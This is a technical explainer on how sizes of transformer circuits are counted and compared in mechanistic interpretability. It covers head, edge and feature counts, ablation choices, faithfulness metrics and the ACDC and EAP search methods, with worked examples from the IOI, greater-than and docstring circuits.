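# Reported sizes of transformer circuits and attribution graphs, and how to compare them

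## What a circuit is and what can be counted in it

In mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer neural networks, a circuit is the part of a network that carries out one behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name. Researchers usually report a circuit's size. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes a circuit of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) describes one of 1,041 edges in CodeLlama-13B, a coding model more than a hundred times larger. The graphs in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) often have hundreds of nodes for a single prompt. These numbers don't show which circuit is largest, because they are counts of different things in different models, and each group had its own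 rule for what to keep and its own test of whether the result works.

Size matters because a circuit is meant to give people something they can understand in place of a model they cannot, and every extra part is one more thing to explain. Bhaskar and colleagues concede that circuits in large models can still have hundreds of edges after very heavy pruning and remain hard to interpret in full.

### The parts of a transformer

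The circuits in this report are all in transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers called its embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the last position into a score, or logit, for every token that could come next.

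The residual stream runs through the stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Each layer reads the stream and adds its output back in, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Each token position has its own stream, which has hundreds of dimensions in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one.

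The first half of each layer consists of attention heads, which move information between token positions. At each position, a head computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. The match between the query at one position and the key at an earlier one determines how strongly the head attends to the earlier position, and the value determines what information the head copies from there. For example, Wang and colleagues studied a task that includes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". At the final "to", some heads in GPT-2 small attend to "Mary" and copy that name forward. The heads in a layer work in parallel and each adds its output to the stream, so researchers can treat them as separate parts. GPT-2 small has twelve layers of twelve heads, 144 in all.

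The second half is the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token position separately and consists of neurons. Each neuron computes a single number from the stream, its activation, and adds a fixed vector to the stream in proportion to that number. One MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so a circuit counted in neurons is drawn from a far larger pool than one counted in heads.

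### Why every earlier part connects to every later one

Number the parts of a model in the order in which they run, and write y₀ for the embedding and yⱼ for the output of part j. Bhaskar and colleagues express the output of part i as

yᵢ = fᵢ(y₀ + y₁ + … + yᵢ₋₁)

where fᵢ is whatever computation part i performs. Every earlier output appears in the sum as a term of its own. A head in the second layer therefore has a direct line to the MLP in the twelfth, however many layers lie between them. (Parts that run side by side, such as two heads of the same layer, do not feed each other.) Elhage and colleagues speak of "virtual weights" here: multiply the output weights of the earlier part by the input weights of the later one, and the product shows how much the second picks up from the first.

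A model can be drawn as a computational graph. Its nodes are the model's parts, and its edges are the connections through which one part's output reaches another. A circuit is a subgraph, meaning some of these nodes and edges. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, describes edges as "abstract objects". An edge between two distant layers is one term in the sum that forms the later layer's input, and it doesn't correspond to any single weight in the model's files.

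As a rule, the number of edges grows with the square of the number of nodes. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) represents GPT-2 small as a graph with 158 nodes (the 144 heads, the twelve MLPs, the input and the output logits) and roughly 32,000 edges. In the last layer, the MLP takes in 156 earlier outputs, which come from the embedding, all 144 heads and the other eleven MLPs. Each head in that layer takes in 144 earlier outputs but has 432 incoming edges, because Khadka counts its query, key and value inputs as three separate targets.

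Researchers choose what counts as a node in a model's graph. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) describe making this choice at the outset, based on how detailed the explanation should be. The choice greatly affects the number of nodes. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) drew graphs of the same language models at two levels of detail. The models had between 234 and 1,188 nodes each when the nodes were heads and whole MLPs, and between 229,376 and 350,208 when the nodes were individual MLP neurons.

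### Removing an edge

To find out whether a part matters, researchers replace its output with some other value and see what changes. This is called ablation.

A miniature model might have four nodes that run in order: the embedding E, one head A, one MLP B and the output O. Each node feeds all the later ones, which gives six edges. Suppose that, in one dimension of the residual stream, E contributes 2 and A contributes 3 on the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", so B reads 5. Suppose also that A contributes 1 on a corrupted prompt, which has the same wording but different names. To remove the edge from A to B, a researcher runs the original prompt but gives B the sum 2 + 1 = 3, while O still receives A's original contribution of 3. The graph then has five edges and still four nodes. Removing node A entirely is blunter, because B and O would both receive the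 1.

The replacement value is also a choice. The 1 came from a corrupted prompt, a method called activation patching, resample ablation or interchange ablation. Zero ablation would replace A's output with 0, and B would read 2. Mean ablation would replace it with A's average over some set of prompts; if that average is 2, B would read 4. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results, perhaps because later parts rely on the average output of earlier ones as a kind of constant, so they used means. Mean ablation removes information that varies across the reference prompts, such as which name a head is passing on, but keeps what they share, such as the fact that it is passing on a name. Conmy and colleagues prefer values from corrupted prompts, citing the argument that zeros and means both push a model into states it would never reach in normal use.

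The choice of ablation can affect the size of a circuit. As Miller, Chughtai and Saunders argue in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024), the ablation helps define the task the circuit has to perform. If the parts outside the circuit are replaced with their mean activations or their activations on corrupted prompts, they still supply generic grammar. Setting them to zero removes that grammar, so the circuit may need extra parts to make up for it.

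### Faithfulness

Faithfulness is how closely the circuit alone reproduces the behaviour of the full model. To measure it, researchers ablate everything outside the circuit, run the model, and compare the output with that of the untouched model. For the name task the usual comparison is the logit difference: the score of the right name minus the score of the wrong one. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, put such a metric on a fixed scale:

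faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(full) − m(empty))

Here m is the logit difference, and "empty" stands for the model with every node ablated. If the full model has a logit difference of 4, the empty model 1 and the circuit 3.4, the circuit's faithfulness is (3.4 − 1) / (4 − 1), or 0.8. Miller and colleagues, working on the circuit from GPT-2 small, instead report the circuit's logit difference as a percentage of the full model's, without subtracting a baseline. The circuit in this example would then score 3.4 / 4, or 85 per cent.

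The other common metric is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution over next tokens is from another and is zero when the two match. Khadka turns it into a score by dividing the circuit's divergence by that of a model with every edge cut, then subtracting the result from 1. The two metrics can conflict. Conmy and colleagues note that a circuit can have a larger logit difference than the full model. This can happen when the circuit leaves out heads that push against the right answer, as some heads in GPT-2 small do. Under KL divergence, any such departure from the full model counts as an error.

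Researchers also differ on what counts as outside a circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) scores circuits in two ways. At the edge level, every edge outside the circuit carries its corrupted value, so B in the miniature model reads 3. At the source level, a node with at least one edge in the circuit passes its original output along all its edges. A still has its edge to O, so B reads 5 and the removal has no effect. The circuit has five edges in both cases, but the source-level test is easier to pass.

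### Why some researchers count features

Heads and neurons are built into the model, but they may be the wrong units for explaining it. Ameisen and colleagues point out that large components do many unrelated jobs, and that single neurons are often polysemantic, meaning they respond to a mixture of unrelated concepts. A likely reason is superposition. A model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them. This is why researchers are interested in features, which are directions in the model's activations learned by an auxiliary network. Each feature is active on few inputs and often has a readable meaning. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) describes a feature in GPT-2 small that responds most strongly to endings of European surnames, mainly Polish ones, such as "kowski" and "owsky".

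The auxiliary network in their case is a transcoder, which is trained to predict an MLP's output from the same input. It has many more units than the MLP, and a training penalty keeps most of them at zero. Each unit is a feature with two vectors. The encoder vector determines how active the feature is on a given input, and the decoder vector, scaled by that activity, is what the feature adds to the output. The direct contribution of one feature to a later one at the same token position is its activity times the dot product of its decoder vector with the later feature's encoder vector, and the dot product is the same for every prompt. This makes circuits much easier to trace than in the original MLP, where following the same influence could involve an unmanageable number of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity.

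A per-layer transcoder imitates the MLP of one layer. A cross-layer transcoder has features that read the stream at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Both kinds create a very large pool of possible nodes. Each of the Qwen-3 transcoders in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) has 163,840 features. Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders with up to 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, but only about a hundred features are active at any one token position. Because transcoders are approximations, a circuit of features describes a stand-in for the model, and the stand-in may not work the way the model does.

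Researchers disagree about whether features are useful enough to justify the auxiliary network they require. Arora and colleagues found neuron circuits as small and as faithful as circuits built from the features of sparse autoencoders, which are related to transcoders. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined 13 publicly available transcoders and found that many features closely match a single neuron, both in what activates them and in what they write. These features account for around half of all feature activity in late layers. Transcoders did better than neurons on narrow concepts. When the researchers looked for units that fire on a particular two-word phrase, they found a suitable feature for 75.6 per cent of the phrases and a suitable neuron for almost none.

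### Four checks

Before setting one published size beside another, a reader needs to know four things about each:

1. The unit. The number may count heads, edges, neurons or features, and some authors count the same head again at every token position.
2. The cut-off. Some threshold or rule determined which parts stayed in, and a stricter or looser one would have given a different size.
3. The test. This covers the prompts, the kind of ablation, the score, and how high the score had to be.
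4. The total. A circuit is a share of a full graph, and the graph has to use the same unit. A thousand edges is about 3 per cent of GPT-2 small as Khadka draws it, and less than 0.03 per cent of CodeLlama-13B.

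## Check the unit: heads, positions or edges

Researchers found many of the best-known circuits in language models by hand. They tested one part of a model at a time, usually working backwards from the output, and counted what they found in whatever unit suited the investigation. Conmy and colleagues later rewrote several of these circuits as lists of edges, to use as reference answers for grading automatic search methods. As a result, the same circuit can have two or three published sizes. The most famous one is reported as either 26 heads or 1,041 edges.

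### Finding the right name: 26 heads

The last section's example, in which Mary and John go to the store and John gives someone a drink, comes from a task called indirect object identification (IOI). John's name appears twice, so the model should answer "Mary". Wang and colleagues wrote 15 templates and filled them with random names, places and objects. GPT-2 small scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3 per cent of the time, and the average gap was 3.56 logits. A person could do the task by listing the names, crossing out the one that appears twice and giving the other.

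The circuit does something similar with seven classes of attention heads:

| Class | Heads | What they do in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first one and signal a repeat |
| Previous token heads | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Induction heads | 4 | Use that copy to detect the repeat by another route |
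| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Carry the signal to the last token and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Push against the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Take over if the name movers stop working |

That makes 26 of the model's 144 heads, or 18 per cent.

The total depends on several judgement calls. The backup heads are the largest class, but they don't normally do the name movers' job. Wang and colleagues found them by ablating all three name movers at once, which lowered the logit difference by only 5 per cent because other heads compensated. They then kept the eight heads that belonged to no other class and had an effect above 2 per cent after the ablation, a choice they describe as arbitrary. They call one duplicate token head and two induction heads "fuzzy"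 because their attention is less clear-cut. They included these three only after tracing what feeds the keys of the S-inhibition heads as well as their values. A version without the backup, negative and fuzzy heads has 13 heads and is about as faithful as the full circuit. In an abstract on the NeurIPS website, Wang and colleagues count 28 heads, also in seven classes.

None of these numbers is the minimum for the task. Adhikari (2026), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained small models specifically for IOI, and a model with two layers of one head each did about as well as one with more heads. The 26 heads are the ones that one model, trained on general text, uses for the task.

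### The same heads as a share of positions

Wang and colleagues also report that their circuit contains 1.1 per cent of the model's head-position pairs. This count treats each head at each token position as a separate node. Each class of heads in the circuit works at a single position. The name movers, for instance, act at the last token, and the duplicate token heads act at the second "John". The circuit's 26 heads therefore make 26 pairs, which is 1.1 per cent of the 144 × 16 = 2,304 pairs in a 16-token prompt.

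So 18 per cent and 1.1 per cent describe the same circuit. The second figure also depends on prompt length. With 32 tokens it would fall to about 0.6 per cent, although the heads and their functions would be the same. 18 per cent is the figure to use when comparing IOI with a circuit counted in whole heads.

Both percentages leave out the MLPs. Wang and colleagues let all twelve run normally throughout their main experiments and didn't count them as part of the circuit. They also tried removing MLPs one at a time, which did little harm except for the first, whose removal reversed the sign of the logit difference. Removing all the others together took the logit difference from 3.56 to −1.1, so the wrong name now had the higher logit. The MLPs clearly matter to the task, so the working circuit is 26 heads plus twelve unpruned MLPs.

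### From 26 heads to 1,041 edges

Wang and colleagues drew their circuit as a diagram with arrows between classes of heads. Conmy and colleagues converted it into individual edges so that it could be used to grade automatic methods that return edges. For each arrow, they connected every head in the first class to every head in the second, through either the query or both the key and the value. For example, the arrow from the four S-inhibition heads to the queries of the three name movers becomes twelve edges. They also added all the connections between these heads and the MLPs, which brought the total to 1,041 edges.

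The MLP edges are there for a reason. When Wang and colleagues measured the direct effect of one head on another, they included anything that passed through the MLPs in between. Take a head in layer 7 and another in layer 9 (these papers number layers from 0). In a graph where MLPs are nodes, the link between the two heads needs six edges:

- one straight from the first head to the second
- two from the first head to MLPs 7 and 8
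- one from MLP 7 to MLP 8
- two from those MLPs to the second head.

That covers only one of the second head's three inputs.

Edges like these make up most of the total. A head in layer *l* has *l* earlier MLPs, each of which can feed its query, key and value. Across the 26 heads, this gives 567 edges from MLPs into heads, and another 123 run from heads into MLPs. At least 690 of the 1,041 edges, about two-thirds, therefore have an MLP at one end. The head count leaves out MLPs, so the edge count is not just a finer measurement of the same 26 heads.

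It is also a size that Wang and colleagues never reported. According to auto_circuit's *ioi official*, a page of documentation for a code library used in circuit experiments, the exact set of edges is Conmy and colleagues' definition, and the token positions that the library attaches to them are its author's own reading of the original paper. Someone who cites 1,041 edges should credit the transcription as well as the discovery. (The CodeLlama-13B circuit mentioned in the last section also has 1,041 edges. This is a coincidence, and that circuit is a far smaller share of its model.)

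### Greater-than: where the circuit starts

*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) uses prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" to test GPT-2 small, which should continue with a number above 32. The score is the total probability of the valid two-digit endings minus that of the invalid ones, and the full model reaches 81.7 per cent.

This time the researchers treated MLPs as candidates from the start. They corrupted the direct contribution of each head and each MLP to the output, using a prompt whose first year ended in 01, and found that the last four MLPs mattered most. They then found seven heads that supplied those MLPs with the starting year. The heads attend to the "32" and bring it to the end of the prompt, and the MLPs raise the probability of later years. The score was 72.7 per cent when these seven heads and four MLPs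 ran on the real prompt and most of the model received the corrupted one.

This eleven-part circuit begins halfway through the model and doesn't explain where the inputs to its heads come from. In an appendix, Hanna and colleagues extend it back to the prompt's tokens, which adds MLPs 0 to 3 and three heads in the first layer. The extended circuit has ten heads and eight MLPs, and scores 71.5 per cent. The circuit's size can therefore be reported as 11 or 18, depending on whether the explanation has to start from the prompt.

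Counting an MLP as one part also hides differences among its neurons. Each MLP in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons. In MLP 10, corrupting a single neuron usually had almost no effect on the score. No single neuron computed greater-than, but the ten most important ones, added together, produced a rough version of it, and larger groups produced a sharper one.

The original circuit recovered only 67.8 per cent of the model's performance when the prompt was a rising list of years instead of a sentence. Adding MLP 7 and two more heads raised that to 90.3 per cent.

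### How one shortcut set the figure of 262

The extended greater-than circuit is still incomplete, because it does not trace the inputs to the queries of its seven later heads. Hanna and colleagues traced the values of these heads back to the early layers and assigned the same sources to the keys. In their test, the queries received uncorrupted input from everything earlier in the model.

Allowing every earlier part to feed a head's query causes no trouble in a list of heads and MLPs, but a list of edges must then include every one of those connections. A head in layer *l* of GPT-2 small has 1 + 13*l* possible sources: the embedding, plus twelve heads and one MLP from each earlier layer. The seven heads in the main text, which are in layers 5 to 9, therefore have 631 query edges in total.

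Conmy and colleagues note that such edges would have made up more than half of the circuit. They compromised by connecting only the earlier MLPs to the queries, which gives 48 edges for the same seven heads. Their transcription has 262 edges. auto_circuit's *Greaterthan official* code follows the same rule, with a comment that including every query input would be "A LOT of edges".

The compromise is reasonable for its purpose, since the 262-edge circuit still scores 72 per cent, against 84 per cent for the full model on the same prompts. But the edge count is a poor measure of how much of GPT-2 small the task uses. A reader who compared it with IOI's 1,041 edges might conclude that picking the right name uses four times as much of the model as picking a later year. If Conmy and colleagues had kept all the query edges, the greater-than count would have roughly tripled, and most of that gap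 would have disappeared.

Head counts also make the greater-than circuit look too small next to IOI. IOI has 26 heads and greater-than has seven or ten, but heads perform most of the computation that Wang and colleagues describe in IOI. In greater-than, the MLPs make the comparison and the heads only pass them the number.

### Docstring: 8 heads, 37 edges or 464

The third reference circuit comes from a much smaller model, with four layers of eight attention heads and no MLPs, trained on English text and Python code. A docstring is a description at the top of a Python function and often lists the function's arguments in order. If a function takes the arguments "files, obj, state, size, shape, option" and its docstring has already described "state" and "size", the model should name "shape" next.

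The researchers who found this circuit identified eight heads, a quarter of the model's 32. They tested the heads as a group, without specifying edges, because they had no software for cutting individual connections. They also proposed which connections mattered most. Conmy and colleagues rebuilt and tested both versions:

| Version | Edges | Average logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1,377 | 0.48 |
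| Eight heads, all connections | 464 | −0.62 |
| Proposed connections only | 37 | −1.6 |

The negative scores mean that both circuits, on average, rated a wrong argument above the right one. The 37-edge circuit is impressively small, but it doesn't do the task by this measure. It also leaves out two of the eight heads, which Conmy and colleagues considered irrelevant on these prompts. (Elsewhere in the paper they give its size as 39 edges.)

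The eight heads can't account for all 464 edges in the larger version, which Conmy and colleagues describe as containing all connections between those heads. Three of the heads are in the first layer, two in the second, one in the third and two in the fourth. Connecting them to the input, the output and each other in every possible way takes at most 126 edges, even under the most generous counting rule described below. Most of the 464 must therefore involve heads outside the circuit. Counting every edge that starts at the input or at one of the eight heads gives 465. The published number is probably a count of roughly this kind, which would also fit the original test, in which the researchers replaced the outputs of the other heads and left everything else connected.

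A circuit's size also depends on whether a head is counted separately at each token position. The original work did separate positions, and found that head 4 in the second layer does different jobs at two places in the prompt. Conmy and colleagues merged the positions to save computing time, so this head is a single node with one set of edges in their graph. A count of head-position pairs would include it at least twice.

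Conmy and colleagues also tried their search method on induction, which means continuing a sequence that has appeared before. After "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", for instance, the model should write "ley". They had no complete hand-found circuit to compare their results with, because earlier researchers had only identified individual heads. In a model with two layers of eight heads and no MLPs, those researchers had found two induction heads and one previous token head, which is three of the 16 heads. GPT-2 small also uses induction heads and previous token heads for IOI, but its IOI circuit has five other classes of heads as well.

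### Counting the edges of the full graph

A share is only as good as its denominator, and the number of edges in a full graph also depends on a few conventions. The usual one treats each head's query, key and value inputs as three separate targets, known as a q/k/v split. For a model with *L* layers and *H* heads per layer, the total is

edges = (3H + 1) × Σ (1 + (H + 1)l) + LH + 1 + (H + 1)L

where the sum runs over the layers from l = 0 to l = L − 1.

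Each term in the formula counts a group of edges. Before layer *l*, the residual stream contains 1 + (H + 1)*l* separate outputs: the embedding, plus H heads and one MLP from each earlier layer. Each can feed the layer's 3H head inputs and its MLP, which makes 3H + 1 targets. The MLP also takes input from the H heads in its own layer, which run before it, adding LH edges across the model. The last term, 1 + (H + 1)L, counts the edges from the embedding and from every head and MLP to the output.

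For GPT-2 small, L and H are both 12. The sum is 870, and the total is 37 × 870 + 144 + 157 = 32,491. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) gives the same figure.

Conmy and colleagues, however, report 32,923 edges, which is 432 more, or three for each of the 144 heads. Treating each head's query, key and value as separate nodes, with an edge from each to the head, would account for the difference. The same holds for their two smaller models. Without MLPs, the formula becomes 3H × Σ (1 + Hl) + 1 + HL, which gives 1,281 edges for the docstring model and 257 for the induction model. Adding three edges per head gives the published figures of 1,377 and 305.

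| Model | No q/k/v split | q/k/v split | Split plus three internal edges per head |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 11,611 | 32,491 | 32,923 |
| Docstring model | 449 | 1,281 | 1,377 |
| Induction model | 97 | 257 | 305 |

Counting internal edges adds 1.3 per cent to the total in GPT-2 small and 19 per cent in the induction model. The q/k/v split nearly triples the total in every model. Sparsity figures are therefore wrong when a circuit and its full graph are counted by different rules. A circuit counted without the split but divided by the split total of 32,491 will look almost three times as sparse as it should. This mistake is easy to make because a single paper can contain both kinds of graph. Conmy and colleagues split the heads in most of their experiments but not in the one behind their main IOI diagram. A rounded total may not show which rules were used. *Beyond Patching* (2026)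 puts GPT-2 small at "on the order of" 10,000 edges, which fits all three conventions.

Conmy and colleagues' IOI circuit contains 3.2 per cent of the model's edges, and their greater-than circuit contains 0.8 per cent. The docstring circuit contains 2.7 per cent with the proposed connections and 34 per cent in the 464-edge version. All four percentages use Conmy and colleagues' own totals as the denominator.

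Splitting the graph by token position changes some of these shares. The auto_circuit library can give every edge a separate copy at each position. The greater-than circuit doesn't specify positions, so the library includes every copy of its edges in the circuit. The circuit and the full graph then grow by the same factor, and the share stays the same. The IOI circuit does specify positions, so most copies of its edges fall outside it, and its share shrinks as the prompt gets longer, as it does with head-position pairs.

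Model size has a similar effect. GPT-2 medium has 24 layers of 16 heads, which is 2.7 times as many heads as GPT-2 small. The formula gives it 231,877 edges, about seven times as many. If a circuit's edge count grew in proportion to the number of heads, its share of the edges would fall by more than half, and the larger model would seem to have the sparser circuit.

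## Check the cut-off: how automatic searches decide when to stop

People who look for circuits by hand stop when they are satisfied with the explanation, whereas an automatic search stops according to a number someone has set. Depending on the method, that number is either how much damage removing one edge may do or how many edges to keep, and the reported size follows from it.

### ACDC: a limit on the damage per edge

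Conmy and colleagues wrote ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery) to take over the pruning that researchers had been doing by hand. It starts with the full graph and works backwards:

1. Go to the output node and list its incoming edges, starting with those from the latest layers.
2. Ablate one edge by giving it its value from a corrupted prompt, and run the model.
3. If this raises the KL divergence from the full model by less than a threshold, τ, remove the edge for good. Otherwise put it back.
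4. After testing all the incoming edges, move to the next node back and do the same, until the search reaches the input.

Edges removed early stay removed during the later tests, and whatever is left at the end is the circuit.

For one prompt, the KL divergence is

KL = Σ p(t) × ln(p(t) / q(t))

where p(t) is the probability that the full model gives to token t, q(t) is the probability that the pruned model gives to it, and the sum runs over all tokens. ACDC uses the average over a set of prompts. Suppose the full model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.8 and "John" 0.2. Partway through the search, the pruned model gives them 0.7 and 0.3, a divergence of 0.026. Ablating one more edge shifts this to 0.6 and 0.4, and the divergence to 0.092. The rise is 0.066, so ACDC would remove the edge at a threshold of 0.095 and keep it at 0.0575. Conmy and colleagues used both of these thresholds, for different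 tasks.

A low threshold doesn't guarantee a faithful circuit, because it limits how much removing each edge can increase the divergence, and the total increase can be far larger. In one run on the docstring task, ACDC removed 1,119 edges at a threshold of 0.005 and ended with a divergence of 0.33, 66 times the threshold.

The order of the tests can also affect the result. If two edges do the same job, removing the first does no harm because the second still works, so ACDC keeps only the second. Conmy and colleagues confirmed this in a toy model where either of two heads was enough to produce the output. A circuit from ACDC may therefore list only one of several interchangeable parts and look smaller, which matters for IOI because it has backup heads.

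### One task, three sizes

The docstring task shows how much the settings matter:

| What ACDC optimised | Threshold | Edges | KL divergence | Average logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.095 | 34 | 1.2 | −1.7 |
| Logit difference | 0.067 | 98 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| KL divergence | 0.005 | 258 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| (Full model) | – | 1,377 | 0 | 0.48 |

Lowering the KL threshold from 0.095 to 0.005 increased the circuit from 34 edges to 258 and changed what it does. The smaller circuit scores a wrong argument higher than the right one on average, much like the 37-edge version that Conmy and colleagues built from the circuit found by hand. The larger circuit scores the right argument higher and includes a supporting head that the smaller one leaves out.

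The 98-edge run can't be ranked by strictness against the other two, because its threshold is in logits and theirs are in units of KL divergence. It is still a good circuit for its size, and it scores better than the 464-edge hand-found version on both measures. When Conmy and colleagues repeated this run with zero ablation at the same threshold of 0.067, they got 177 edges, with a much worse divergence of 3.35 and a logit difference of −2.9.

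For IOI, a threshold of 0.0575 gave a circuit with nine heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had found by hand. A threshold of 0.00398 gave a circuit with 443 of the graph's 32,923 edges, or 1.3 per cent. That circuit includes several heads outside the 26.

The two IOI runs also used different graphs, because the nine-head run had no q/k/v split. Omitting the split let the search finish in eight minutes. Showing the effect of the threshold on IOI would require running both searches on the same graph.

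ACDC's best-known result is on the greater-than task, where it kept 68 edges. All 68 are in the 262-edge transcription of the hand-found circuit, and they cover all five of that circuit's component types. This is good evidence that ACDC picked relevant edges, but it left out almost three-quarters of the hand-found circuit, and we can't tell from the overlap which size is closer to what the task requires.

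The setting may also have been favourable. The run used a threshold of 0.01585 and optimised the difference in probability between valid and invalid years instead of the KL divergence. Conmy and colleagues also tested ACDC over a wide range of thresholds and scored how well it separated the hand-found edges from the rest, where 1 is perfect. On the greater-than task, ACDC scored 0.853 with KL divergence and 0.461 with the probability difference.

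### Edge attribution patching: the user picks the size

ACDC is slow because it has to run the model again for every edge it tests. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimate the effect of every edge at once, with two forward passes through the model and one backward pass. Their method, edge attribution patching (EAP), gives the edge from part u to part v the score

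score = (z′ − z) · g

Here z is the output of u on the original prompt and z′ is its output on the corrupted one. The gradient g measures how fast the loss changes as the input to v changes. The loss is usually the negative logit difference.

In the miniature model from the first section, head A contributes 3 on the original prompt and 1 on the corrupted one. Suppose the loss falls by 0.4 for each unit added to the input of MLP B, so that g is −0.4. The edge from A to B then scores (1 − 3) × (−0.4) = 0.8, which is the predicted drop in the logit difference if the edge is removed. Removing an edge with a negative score should help the model give the right answer.

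The user then ranks the edges by the absolute value of their scores and keeps the top k. If a paper reports a 500-edge EAP circuit, the user chose the number 500, and the finding is how faithful those edges are. A cut-off on the scores also sets the circuit's size, because it determines where on the ranked list to stop.

EAP's scores are rough estimates of the effect of ablating each edge. On the docstring task, Syed and colleagues found a weak correlation between the two (R² = 0.27). EAP still matched the hand-found circuits better than ACDC did on two of three tasks. Syed and colleagues recommend running EAP first and then ACDC on the edges that remain. The size of a circuit found this way depends on both methods' cut-offs.

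EAP can also miss interchangeable edges. If either of two edges is enough on its own, a small change to one has no effect, so both can score zero. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) concludes that methods of this kind miss such edges entirely, whereas ACDC finds at least one.

### Integrated gradients

A gradient describes only what happens close to the original prompt. If the loss is flat there, EAP gives the edge a score near zero, even if replacing the whole value would do a lot of damage. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna and colleagues deal with this by averaging the gradient over several points between the corrupted prompt and the original:

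score = (z′ − z) · (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₘ) / m

Hanna and colleagues blend the token embeddings of the two prompts in m steps and measure the gradient at each step. Suppose that in the miniature model the five gradients are −0.8, −0.8, −0.4, 0 and 0, ending at the original prompt. Plain EAP uses only the last gradient and scores the edge at zero. Their version, EAP-IG, uses the average, −0.4, which brings the score back to 0.8. With the five steps they chose, EAP-IG takes about five times as long as EAP. It also works with KL divergence, which EAP can't use because the divergence of an unablated model from itself is at its minimum, where the gradient is zero.

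Hanna and colleagues also changed how edges are selected. The top edges on a ranked list don't always connect to each other, so they build the circuit backwards from the output. At each step they add the highest-scoring edge that leads into a node already in the circuit. They then delete dead ends, so a circuit can finish with fewer edges than the user asked for.

Their paper also shows the risk of judging a circuit by its resemblance to a hand-found one. The smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90 per cent of the nodes in the hand-found IOI circuit had a faithfulness of zero. For greater-than, the equivalent circuit had a faithfulness of 51 per cent.

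### How many edges a task needs

These methods give a meaningful size when researchers fix a level of faithfulness and look for the smallest circuit that reaches it. Hanna and colleagues aimed for at least 85 per cent faithfulness with 1 to 2 per cent of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges, or roughly 325 to 650 edges. They tried sizes from 30 to 1,000 edges, and went up to 2,000 if nothing smaller worked.

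| Task | Example | Edges needed with EAP-IG |
|---|---|---|
| Greater-than, number sequences | "1629, 1671, 1692, 1741, 17" | 200 |
| Greater-than, prices | "The ring's price ranges from $ 1741 to $17" | 300 |
| Countries and capitals | "Tirana, the capital of" | 300 |
| Naming a category | "diamonds, and other" | Up to 2,000 |
| IOI | "…John gave a bottle of milk to" | Not reached; faithfulness levelled off at about 0.6 |

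Above 100 edges, the tested sizes were 100 apart, so "300" means that 300 edges were enough and 200 were not. IOI circuits built from the measured effects of ablating each edge did better than those built from EAP-IG's estimates. The failure on IOI is therefore at least partly due to errors in those estimates, and doesn't show that the task needs a very large circuit.

The required level of faithfulness can matter more than the task. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, used EAP-IG on two versions of GPT-2 small. One had further training on ordinary web text, and the other had adversarial training, which uses inputs altered slightly to make the model fail. Both had over 99 per cent accuracy on IOI.

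| Faithfulness required | Edges, ordinary training | Edges, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

For the ordinary model, raising the level from 85 to 95 per cent increases the circuit from 3 to 49 per cent of the graph. The level also determines which model has the smaller circuit. At 70 per cent it is the ordinary model, and at 90 per cent it is the adversarially trained one. Elimadi tested only widely spaced sizes, so the ties at 1,000 may hide real differences, but the gaps at 90 and 95 per cent are too large to result from the spacing.

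These percentages aren't on the same scale as those of Hanna and colleagues. Elimadi's corrupted prompts swap the two names, so a model with every edge ablated should favour the wrong name about as strongly as the full model favours the right one. If the logit difference is −4 for the ablated model and 4 for the full model, a circuit with a difference of 2.4 scores (2.4 + 4) / (4 + 4), or 80 per cent. Hanna and colleagues put a third name in the corrupted prompt, so their baseline is near zero and the same circuit would score about 60 per cent.

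The steps between tested sizes get coarser in bigger models. *GKnow* (2026) studies gender bias and factual gender in language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. It looks for circuits that recover at least 80 per cent of performance, trying 10,000 edges, then 20,000, then 30,000. Each step is less than 1 per cent of the graph, but the smallest circuit the study can report has 10,000 edges, even if a few hundred would be enough.

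### Does better edge selection help?

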